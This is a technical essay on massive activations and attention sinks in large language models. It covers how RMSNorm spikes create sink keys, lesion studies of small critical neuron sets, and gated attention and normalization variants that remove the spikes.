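Once the spikes are in the residual stream, every later block applies RMSNorm to the first token's activations, dividing them by their root mean square. At the average sizes that Sun and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B, the two spikes make this divisor about 46.4. If the other 4,094 channels have a root mean square of 0.5, zeroing both spikes lowers the divisor to 0.5.

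| Value in the hidden state | After RMSNorm | After RMSNorm, with both spikes zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,557 | 55.1 | 0 |
| −1,507 | −32.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

The spikes make up more than 99.9% of the squared length of the normalized vector. Whatever the token was, the next block receives almost the same two numbers, with values near zero everywhere else. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the hidden states of different spike tokens in Llama-2-7B and found that they pointed in varying directions before block 4 and in nearly the same direction after it.

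The learned gains reduce the contrast between channels but don't remove it. Li, Jiang and colleagues measured the first token of Llama-2-7B after normalization, gains included, and found 1.26 in channel 2533 against an average of 0.0048. That is a ratio of 263, compared with several thousand in the hidden state, so the gain for this channel must be unusually small.

A head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized hidden state by a matrix $W_K$, which has one row per channel. With only two channels of any size, the key is almost a fixed combination of two rows:

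$$k_s\approx55.1\,(W_K)_a-32.5\,(W_K)_b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the spike channels. If the rows are of similar size and unrelated, the other 4,094 channels together change the key by only about 1% of its length. The spike token therefore has nearly the same key in every text.

A constant key doesn't guarantee attention, because the queries also have to match it. In layer 3 of Llama-2-7B and beyond, Sun and colleagues found that the attention scores of ordinary tokens, before softmax, are mostly negative, while those of spike tokens are slightly positive. A modest gap is enough. If one spike token scores 1 and 99 ordinary tokens score −5 each, softmax gives the spike token

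$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+99\,e^{-5}}\approx80\%$$

of the attention. If it also scored −5, it would get 1%.

The gap opens only in some heads. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the queries in sink heads lie closer to the fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, while other heads show no such preference and attend by content. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that in heads where the direction most amplified by the query matrix lined up with the sink's key, the sink's score was positive for nearly every token.

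### Why setting the spike to zero does so much damage

Zeroing both spikes in the worked example makes every other channel of the first token about 93 times larger when it reaches the next block. The token loses its fixed key and no longer draws attention away from the rest of the text, so heads that had been nearly idle now add full-strength averages of other tokens. Setting the spikes to their average values instead avoids these changes because it preserves both the normalization divisor and the key.

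In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) tested how much of the damage comes from losing the sink. Li set the three largest channels of each model to zero or to their median after every block, and did the same to three random channels for comparison.

| Model | Attention to first token, intact | Spike channels held down | Loss, intact | Spike channels held down |
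|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.7% | 55.0% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64.0% | 71.3% | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Holding down random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B, holding down the spike channels almost eliminated the sink, and the attention it had received spread thinly over the text. Attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed, so the spike channels in this model seem to support the sink specifically.

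GPT-2 and Pythia still broke down when Li suppressed their large channels, even though they kept their attention sinks. Losing the sink therefore can't be the only reason removing these channels is destructive, at least in these two models, which use LayerNorm. Li suppressed the channels on every token, not just the first, and in Pythia every token has large values, so some of the damage probably comes from ordinary tokens. The test used only eight sequences, but changes this large are unlikely to be chance.

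The spike produces the attention sink in Llama-3-8B, but the result also means that GPT-2 and Pythia must have another way of making one that doesn't need these three channels.

### Few writers, many readers

The third test for a connective core requires many different writers and many different readers. The spike seems to meet the requirement for readers. After it arrives, every block receives the first token in its normalized form, and in Llama-3-8B that token receives about two thirds of all attention. The readers probably do various jobs, since heads in nearly every layer can read the token.

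Massive activations don't qualify as hubs on the writing side, as the small number of neurons behind the super weights already suggested. Dozens of later blocks can add to the same channels, but adding 26 to a spike of 2,557 changes it by only 1%, and normalization removes part of that change. The early attention blocks do prepare the token by turning it towards $s$, but the first token can attend only to itself, so they have no information from other tokens to add.

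The participation coefficient can express this imbalance. Suppose the readers were spread evenly over five modules, while all the input came from one. The score would be

$$P=1-\tfrac12\left(1+5\times0.2^2\right)=0.4$$

compared with 0.8 if the input were spread as evenly as the output. With a single source module, the score can never reach 0.5, however many modules read the result.

Spikes also form on tokens that have gathered almost no information from other tokens, whereas a hub should form where information from many places comes together. The first token spikes because it cannot attend to other tokens, and a period spikes when it attends mostly to itself in the early heads. Li, Jiang and colleagues turned an ordinary token into a sink by cutting it off from all earlier tokens.

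## Three to a few dozen neurons whose joint removal breaks a model

The searches for super weights and super experts started from extreme values. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, instead drew on the observation that damage to small groups of neurons in the brain can disrupt memory or movement. They looked for similarly critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a small set, often of three or four neurons, whose joint removal raised perplexity at least tenfold.

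### Noise first, then lesions

The first stage of the search ranks all neurons by how strongly they react to noise. Qin and colleagues ran a 30-token passage from Wikipedia through the model and recorded the value $A_s$ of every neuron $s$. Then they added random noise to the tokens' starting vectors, ran the model again, and repeated this 100 times. A neuron's score is its average change:

$$\text{Imp}(s)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\left|A_s-A_s^{(k)}\right|$$

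In the second stage, they set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity on the passage had risen tenfold.

The score measures absolute change, so it tends to be higher for neurons with large values. A neuron with a value of 400 scores 4 if noise shifts it by 1%, while a neuron with a value of 0.2 scores 0.2 even if noise doubles it. The search therefore selects for size, but only indirectly.

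| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.18 | 1.76 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.92 | 1.59 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.54 | 3.85 million |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
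| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The number of neurons that must be removed to break a model doesn't depend on the model's size in any obvious way. It is 28 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but three for the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Removing a larger set can also do less damage. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, zeroing even 1,000 neurons did not raise perplexity a hundredfold.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search found the same three neurons with 16 passages in five languages. Zeroing the neurons found in one model also broke closely related models, so the dependence probably arises in the original training. Zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons did far less harm. The neurons the search found pass the first test for a connective core, although the random neurons were not matched to them by layer.

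Nearly all the critical neurons are in down-projections, mostly in the first and last few layers. Qin and colleagues connect this with super weights in the slides for their 2026 conference talk. The paper identifies a neuron only by its layer and index, but it treats the gate, up and down projections as separate sites, so a "neuron" of a down-projection is presumably one of its outputs, which is a channel of the block's update to the residual stream. Massive activations enter the residual stream through outputs of this kind.

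(The paper's neuron count is puzzling. It gives the 72-billion-parameter model over 1.1 billion neurons, although all its linear layers together have only about 7 million outputs.)

### Three of the four can go

Qin and colleagues then zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of neurons zeroed.

| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
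|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

If the four neurons' effects in the smaller model were independent, they would multiply to give a perplexity of about 19.6. The search would have stopped at three neurons if removing the top three had raised perplexity tenfold, which partly explains why removing three is not enough. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the other three trios also fall short of a tenfold increase, so their results are more informative.

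The results look more like redundancy, where any one of the four neurons can perform most of their shared function alone, so lesioning one unit at a time would not identify any of them. Qin and colleagues instead interpret the sudden collapse as the failure of a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others, but then removing one should break the circuit.

Normalization could produce this redundancy without any circuit. Suppose that four of a token's 2,048 channels hold a value of 200 and the rest have a root mean square of 0.5. The RMSNorm divisor is then about 8.9. Zeroing one, two or three of the large channels lowers the divisor to 7.7, 6.3 or 4.4, so the ordinary channels enter the next block at up to twice their original size. Zeroing the fourth lowers the divisor to 0.5 and makes the ordinary channels another nine times larger. Any one of the four large channels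 is therefore enough to keep the ordinary channels from growing more than about twofold.

### What the precision test rules out

Qin and colleagues reject the idea that the neurons they found are "merely scale outliers". Their main evidence is that zeroing the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct raises perplexity to the same 1.59 million whether numbers are stored in 16, 32 or 64 bits (fp16, fp32 or fp64).

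The test rules out rounding error, which would shrink as the number of bits grows. It doesn't show whether the neurons have unusually large values. A value of 400 is the same in all three formats, so if the model depends on it, removing it does the same damage in each.

They also report that zeroing the neurons changed the average "RMSNorm value" by exactly zero. The change would be zero if they measured the learned gains, which are fixed, or the size of RMSNorm's output before the gains, which is always 1. The change in the divisor is very unlikely to be zero in a model that has just collapsed. They also removed the normalization from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at a time. With the four neurons zeroed, perplexity still ranged from 67,000 to 3.8 million, but the other layers still had their normalization, so this check doesn't rule out normalization as the cause.

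The paper gives no channel numbers for its critical neurons, so a reader can't compare them with the known channels of massive activations. It leaves a possible link with attention sinks to future work. In three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, zeroing up to 1,000 neurons ranked by activation size did only modest damage, which counts against the idea that the critical neurons are simply those with the largest activations. But the paper doesn't explain how this ranking combined values across tokens, and a ranking that used only the last token, for example, would miss a spike on the first.

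An experiment in the appendix is more informative. Qin and colleagues multiplied the critical neurons by various factors instead of removing them.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

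Reversing the sign of a neuron's value changes it twice as much as zeroing it, but leaves perplexity far lower. RMSNorm would explain this, because its divisor depends on the squares of the values and so ignores their signs. It would also explain why halving the neurons' values is almost harmless, since a token's two main spikes keep nearly the same normalized values when both shrink by half. It doesn't explain why multiplying the values by five harms Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct so much. Perhaps the neurons also have moderate values on ordinary tokens, where normalization would cancel less of the increase.

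### The same model, searched by size

Subramanian and colleagues had zeroed the two largest weights in Llama-3.2-1B, the base version of the model in the subset test, without any effect. The subset test instead zeroed down-projection outputs, and zeroing one output removes the contributions of all 8,192 weights in its row, whatever their size.

The two largest weights are probably unimportant, since zeroing them in the earlier test did not raise perplexity at all. Redundancy is unlikely to explain that result. If both had been super weights, two of the four critical channels would have remained, but zeroing any two of the four neurons raised perplexity by 6 to 10%.

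The four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found may well be the channels of the massive activations. Mao and colleagues found that the feed-forward block in the second layer of Llama-3.2-1B produces the spike. The same block contains the four super weights on neuron 1417, each in a different row, so together they feed four channels. The matching number doesn't show that these channels are the four critical neurons.

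One control is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Neuron 1417's value is the product of its gate and up values, so zeroing the up value should remove the whole spike, but when Qin and colleagues zeroed the ten top-ranked values in the up-projections, perplexity rose only to 74. Perhaps neuron 1417 was not among the ten, or losing the spike is not enough to cause the full collapse. The paper also prints the same numbers in another table as the result of zeroing random gate values, so it is unclear what this control measured. In a similar intervention, Oh and colleagues found that removing the gate and up weights of only three neurons in the spike-writing block clearly harmed Llama models of every size.

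### Four neurons in one vision-language model, over a thousand in another

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) extended the search to models that describe images. They asked two models to describe pictures of ten kinds of object and zeroed the top-ranked neurons in order. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity rose tenfold in one step and its description no longer matched the picture.

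In LLaVA-1.5-7B, zeroing four outputs of the down-projections was enough to break the model for every kind of object, raising perplexity from between 2 and 3.3 to over 10,000. Two of the four are in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting from zero. LLaVA's language model is a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, where the feed-forward block of layer 1 writes the spike and that of layer 30 cancels it. Sun and colleagues found the spike in two channels, which matches the two outputs zeroed in each layer. Lu and colleagues don't give channel numbers either, but this is the best evidence so far that a small critical set found by lesioning consists of the channels with massive activations.

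The pair in layer 1 may be the only one that is necessary. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size, which would put both pairs near the top because the outputs that cancel the spike are about as large as those that produce it. They acknowledge that they have not shown the set to be minimal.

The other model, InstructBLIP, seemed far more robust. Depending on the object in the picture, making the model collapse took 1,200 to 10,600 gate neurons or 1,000 to 14,400 outputs of the down-projections. These numbers reflect the search more than the model, because InstructBLIP's language model is a fine-tuned version of the original Llama-7B, which Yu and colleagues broke by zeroing a single weight. Fine-tuning probably didn't remove this dependence, since it persisted in the fine-tuned models that Qin and colleagues tested.

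Lu and colleagues ranked the two models' neurons differently. For InstructBLIP, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the neuron affects the model's loss. Because normalization mostly cancels small changes in a spike, the spike can have a gradient near zero even though removing it would break the model. Qin and colleagues tried ranking by gradient in three large models, and it also failed to find the critical neurons. Zeroing the known super weight in InstructBLIP would show whether the model is really robust.

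Removing LLaVA's critical neurons also breaks the model on text alone, so they don't seem to be a link between vision and language. InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which passes information from the image to the language model, behaves more like such a link. Zeroing 30 to 150 of its 9,216 neurons made the descriptions stop matching the pictures, while perplexity rose only two- to threefold. But the designers put the Q-Former on the only route between vision and language, so this is not a hub that emerged in training.

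### An average that did not help

Qin and colleagues didn't try mean replacement, so their experiments can't show whether the critical neurons need to vary. Ji, Chen and colleagues tried it in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) on a related set they call keystone neurons. They searched attention and feed-forward blocks for neurons that stay highly active while a model answers four prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages. Their sets are larger than those of Qin and colleagues, with 42 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

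In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 keystone neurons cut accuracy on four benchmarks to zero. Accuracy was also zero when Ji and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with its average over the model's responses, and when they replaced it with its value on the first generated token. They conclude that the model needs the neurons' exact values on each token. If they are right, these are the first units in this line of work to clearly pass the second test.

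One reason to doubt this is that Ji and colleagues also found that the activations of keystone neurons vary little relative to their average. Replacing such an activation with its average should usually change it only slightly, so a complete collapse suggests that the average was badly wrong for some tokens. The averages came from generated tokens, while massive activations usually occur on the first token of the prompt. If the replacement also applied while the model was processing the prompt, it would have erased any spike on that token, much as zeroing does.

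A score of zero can also exaggerate the damage. Zeroing 126 keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy on general knowledge from 82% to zero, yet perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. For mean replacement, Ji and colleagues report only accuracy, so it isn't clear how well the model could still predict text. A better test would use separate averages for spike tokens and ordinary tokens, as Owen and colleagues did for massive activations, and measure perplexity. The four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct would be a good first case.

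## Models trained with different normalization or attention

The lesion experiments all damaged models that had already adapted to their large values. The fourth test instead measures how well a model performs if it never develops them. Several groups have trained such models from scratch by changing how attention or normalization works.

### Explicit attention biases

In their 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues gave every attention head an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$, both of them learned parameters:

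$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,[K^\top\;\,k']}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

The head attends to this pair as if it were an extra token present in every text. If massive activations serve to supply a fixed key and value, the extra pair should make them unnecessary.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three small GPT-2 models, each trained on about 2 billion tokens: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with extra key-value pairs in its attention. All three scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is probably the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Massive activations formed in the standard model and the sink-token model, but not in the model with the extra pairs, which gave most of its attention to those pairs from the earliest layers on.

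Sun and colleagues also tried fixing the extra key and value at zero, adding a learned entry to each query and key, and adding a constant vector to the head's output. None of these three changes prevented massive activations. The failure of the constant vector fits An and colleagues' view that massive activations scale attention to suit the context. Adding a constant can't change how strongly a head attends to the rest of the text, whereas an extra key can, because each query matches it to a different degree.

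However, Owen and colleagues found that zeroing GPT-2's massive activations does almost no harm, so training a version without them was unlikely to hurt its performance much.

### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave the model a more direct way to turn a head down. Once a head has computed its output $Y$, a gate multiplies every entry by a number between 0 and 1:

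$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW)$$

Here $X$ is the normalized hidden state of the attending token, $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. When the text contains nothing useful to a head, the gate can bring the head's output close to zero, so the head doesn't need a sink to absorb its attention.

The team, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Each figure in the table is the average of the largest activations in each layer, so a model's single largest activation is higher than the figure shown.

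| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation, layer average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One number per channel of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Per channel, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

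A gate replaces the sink when it can shut a particular head almost completely for a particular token. A gate that can't close below 0.5 leaves the sink and the large activations almost intact, and so, to a lesser degree, does a gate that doesn't depend on the input.

The size of the heads' outputs also supports this. In the model with a per-channel gate, the gate lets through 11.6% of a head's output on average. The mean output size was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the size in the model with no gate. Gates and sinks therefore reduce what heads add to the residual stream by about the same amount.

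The gated models do better than the model with massive activations, and the extra parameters don't explain why. Giving each layer 16 more query heads adds as many parameters as the per-channel gate but lowers perplexity only to 5.953. The improvement may still have causes other than the absence of massive activations. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847, and Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinear step that a gate adds. The better scores therefore don't show that massive activations made the first model worse. The fourth test requires only that the models without them are no worse.

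Gating also lowered perplexity over longer training. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130, even though the gated model had smaller feed-forward blocks to keep the total number of parameters the same.

Long texts should be especially hard for a model without a connective core, because it has to combine information from distant parts of the text. At 32,000 tokens, the gated version of this model scored 79.8 on a long-context benchmark, and the ungated version scored 79.5. After the team extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their position encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The second gap may overstate the gated model's advantage on long texts, because the ungated model's attention sink may adapt poorly to the change in position encoding.

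Other groups have found the same effect on activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest value in a Qwen model with 1 billion parameters was 17,536 without gating and 378 with it. In Pythia-410M, the average of each layer's largest value reached 320 during training, but never exceeded 69.4 in the gated version. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the published effect of gating, but their models had only about 1 million parameters.

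### Changing the normalization

Sun, Canziani and colleagues left attention alone in another set of experiments and changed the normalization. They trained 7-billion-parameter models of the Llama type from scratch, on what the paper gives as 100 billion tokens. (The training settings it lists, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion.)

One change was to add a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, which rescales the block's output before it enters the residual stream. Engineers call this sandwich normalization. A variant of it normalizes only the queries and keys on the way into attention, rather than the whole input. The most radical change replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which treats each channel separately:

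$$\text{DyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i$$

The tanh function flattens large inputs towards 1 or −1. The parameters $\alpha$, $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned. A huge value in one channel has no effect on the others, unlike with RMSNorm.

In the table, a sink head is one that gives, on average, more than 30% of its attention to a single token in the first half of the text.

| Normalization | Peak activation | Sink heads | Perplexity |
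|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

None of the changes made perplexity worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations are a by-product of the standard design, which lets blocks add values of any size to the residual stream. They report no measure of quality other than perplexity for these models, and the perplexity differences are too small to show that the alternatives are better.

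Sandwich normalization probably leaves a moderate peak because it limits each block's output but not the running total. With 4,096 channels, RMSNorm can't output more than 64 in any one channel before the learned gains, but several blocks can add to the same channel. The version with normalized queries and keys follows the design of the Olmo models, which may explain why Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

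The attention sinks persisted in all three models, so a sink can form without a spike. In the DynamicTanh model, the first token was still the sink even though activations stayed small. In Qiu, Wang and colleagues' experiments, value gating shrank activations about eightfold, but the first token still received almost 30% of the attention.

Training can also produce massive activations with few attention sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models to predict only tokens at position 1,024 or later, the share of sink heads fell to 13% or less and perplexity stayed at 10.1, but the peak activation rose to 38,470 in one model and 42,365 in another. They conclude that models use sinks mainly to make predictions from short contexts. However, they measured sink heads on 64-token texts, shorter than any context these models had learned to predict from, so the fall may partly reflect unfamiliar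 input.

The same experiments show that spikes can form without the quadratic amplifier. A model whose feed-forward blocks use GELU and have no gate reached a peak of 3,369 and the same perplexity as the standard model. Even a model with only attention and no feed-forward blocks reached 637, although its perplexity was 10.8. SwiGLU makes it easy to write a spike in one step, while models without it build one more slowly.

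### Outlier-driven rescaling and residual sinks

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also from the Qwen team, argues that large values serve a function that models need. It calls this function outlier-driven rescaling, in which a large value passes through a normalization step and changes the size of the other values. On this account, a sink token does this through softmax, by taking attention away from other tokens. A residual sink, which is a channel that stays large on nearly all tokens, does it through RMSNorm.

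RMSNorm seems unsuited to this at first, since without its gains it gives every hidden state the same length. The trick lies in the learned gain of the large channel. Suppose that this channel makes up a fraction $r$ of the hidden state's length. If its gain is a fraction $\kappa$ of the largest gain $g_{\max}$, the root-mean-square size of the normalized output is at most

$$g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\kappa^2r^2}$$

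When $\kappa$ is close to zero, the large channel almost disappears from the output, and the other channels are scaled to at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of full size, where $r$ is the large channel's share of the length. If that share is 60%, the next block receives the other channels at up to 80% of full size. At 95%, the limit is about 31%. Changing the value of this one channel can therefore strengthen or weaken everything a block receives from a token.

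Trained models do have such gains. In one of the team's mixture-of-experts models, the residual sink was channel 304. Its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains in the model were close to 1. With 2,048 channels, a gain of 0.004 lowers RMSNorm's cap on a channel from about 45 to 0.18. A block with this gain gets very little information from the value of channel 304, although the channel still affects everything else the block receives.

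Many later blocks read such a channel only in a weak sense, because it just rescales the other channels. It could carry information between specialised parts only if its size varied with the text and later blocks responded to the change in scale. Qiu, Huang and colleagues describe residual sinks as independent of the particular input, but they did not replace one with its average value, which would test this directly.

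To test whether models need the rescaling, researchers trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens while interfering with the large values. Clipping caps every value in the residual stream at a fixed limit.

| Change | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipping at 100 or 10 | – | diverged |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
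| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Without gated attention, limiting activations to 100 made training fail. With it, a model whose activations never exceeded 10 trained normally, and its loss was only 0.003 higher, which is about 0.3% in perplexity. Most of the need for large activations therefore comes from attention. Residual sinks also seem to help a little, but a difference of 0.003 may be within the variation between training runs.

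Clipping could also destabilize training regardless of what the clipped values were for, because a value at the limit no longer responds to small changes and so passes no training signal back. Qiu, Wang and colleagues had already found that clipping each block's output at 100 or 300 did not stabilize training at a high learning rate, while sandwich normalization did. Both methods restrict large outputs, so the divergence under clipping is weak evidence that a model needs such outputs.

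The last two rows of the table add substitutes for the residual sink. PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned number just before RMSNorm, so the large value can come from this parameter and the activations in the residual stream can stay smaller. In one channel the learned multiplier reached 7.19, while the ordinary gain after normalization was only 0.06. The channel is thus amplified before normalization and scaled down afterward, as in a residual sink.

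GatedNorm adds a small gate after each normalization step instead. For a normalized hidden state $y$, it computes

$$y'=\sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)\odot y$$

where swish is another name for SiLU, and $W_{\text{down}}$ squeezes the hidden state into a few numbers, such as 16, before $W_{\text{up}}$ expands it again. The gate can weaken any channel directly, so the model has no need for an outlier to do it. With GatedNorm, no learned gain differed from 1 by more than 0.73.

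Qiu, Huang and colleagues also tested GatedNorm in a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The average score on 11 tests rose from 52.7 to 54.8, although a single mathematics test accounts for 0.8 of the 2.1 points. A simpler gate, with one number for the whole hidden state, reduced the residual sinks about as much but hardly improved performance. The better scores must therefore come mainly from GatedNorm's finer control rather than from the loss of the outliers.

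### Why the two groups disagree about DynamicTanh

Replacing RMSNorm with DynamicTanh barely changed perplexity in one set of experiments but raised loss substantially in the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report a perplexity of 10.0 with DynamicTanh and 10.1 with RMSNorm. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that the replacement raised loss from 1.964 to 2.216, which would correspond to an increase in perplexity from about 7.1 to 9.2.

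The most likely reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter baseline at 0.0043. DynamicTanh diverged at that rate, and of the four rates they tried with it, only the lowest, 0.0005, worked. They therefore compared a baseline trained at a rate that suited it with a DynamicTanh model trained at a rate more than eight times lower, and they do not report how the baseline performs at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained all their models in this comparison at 0.0003, a rate at which DynamicTanh might be expected to be stable.

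On this reading, both results can be right, because RMSNorm and its outliers let a model train stably at high learning rates, an advantage that doesn't show at low rates. Model size could matter too, since larger models usually need lower rates. The amount of training also differs, and if the 7-billion-parameter models saw only 10 billion tokens, a gap might have opened later. Training the 2-billion-parameter baseline at a learning rate of 0.0005 would show how much of the loss is due to the learning rate.

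The Qwen team's other DynamicTanh models show that gates can compensate for most of what is lost when DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm. Each row compares a DynamicTanh model with an RMSNorm model that has similar gates.

| Gates | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DynamicTanh | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 2.216 | 0.252 |
| On attention | 1.957 | 2.041 | 0.084 |
| On attention and after normalization | 1.951 | 1.969 | 0.018 |

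(The paper gives the first gap as 0.259, which doesn't match the losses it reports.) With gated attention, the DynamicTanh model could also train at the baseline's learning rate, although it did best at about half that rate.

The choice of feed-forward block follows the same pattern. Replacing SwiGLU's gating function with a sigmoid, which can't exceed 1, cut the peak activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. With gated attention, the sigmoid version did slightly better than SwiGLU, with a loss of 1.955 against 1.957.

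### Moving the function elsewhere

The two groups disagree more about whether "artifact" is the right label than about the facts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call massive activations an artifact because a model can perform just as well without them. Qiu, Huang and colleagues say outliers are "not mere artifacts" because a model without them needs something else to do the rescaling. Both have shown that a gate can do most of this rescaling and learned parameters can do some of it.

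Each attention gate acts on a single head, reads only the current token's hidden state, and affects other heads only through the output it scales. A model with such gates has thousands of local controls in place of one or two shared tokens. If those shared tokens had been hubs linking specialised processes, local controls could not have replaced them without hurting performance. Massive activations therefore fail the fourth test, and their replacement by local gates suggests that their function was to regulate rather than to connect. Residual sinks probably fail it too, since GatedNorm reduces them and the loss still improves slightly.

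Gated models could still have a connective core made of units with ordinary values, which none of these experiments looked for.

Massive activations may also help during training, even if they add nothing to the finished model's computation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) builds on what it calls the gradient-sink account. During training, corrections called gradients flow from each prediction back to the tokens it used. A token that receives attention from hundreds of later tokens collects gradients from all of them. A massive activation would shrink these gradients, because RMSNorm divides them by the same large number as the hidden state. The researchers who proposed the account tested it with V-scale, a change that weakens the gradients arriving through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank while the attention sinks remained, much as they did when Qiu, Wang and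 colleagues gated the values.

Changing the residual stream can remove the spikes too. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) compares a standard model with two designs that replace the simple running total of layer outputs. In one, Attention Residuals, each layer uses attention to weight the outputs of earlier layers. Large activations appeared after the seventh layer of the standard model and persisted, but neither of the other designs showed significant ones.

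Some redesigns do not eliminate massive activations. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, they formed again inside the models' protected stream, and pressure to keep that stream sparse made them larger. They may have returned because the stream provides a separate place to store the answer but doesn't give attention heads a new way to reduce their output.

### Released models without massive activations

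Some widely used models already include these changes. Qiu, Huang and colleagues examined four large open models on the same texts.

| Model | Addition to attention | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Gate | No | Yes |
| GPT-OSS | Learned sink | No | Yes |

GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025, adds a learned term to the denominator of softmax. The version that failed in Sun and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments was similar, but its extra key and value were zero, so the model could not learn how much attention the extra term received. Real tokens in GPT-OSS do not act as sinks or hold extreme values.

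In Qwen3-Next, the largest value in the residual stream was only 38.5, but channel 1572 stayed larger than all the others across tokens. Gating attention removes the need for a sink token but doesn't change RMSNorm, so the residual sink is still useful.

In Qwen3-235B-A22B, massive activations and outlier features overlap in channel 1423. Channels 1423 and 1806 both exceed 1,000 on the first token, and channel 1423 is also large on most other tokens. Sun and colleagues found no such overlap in Llama 2.

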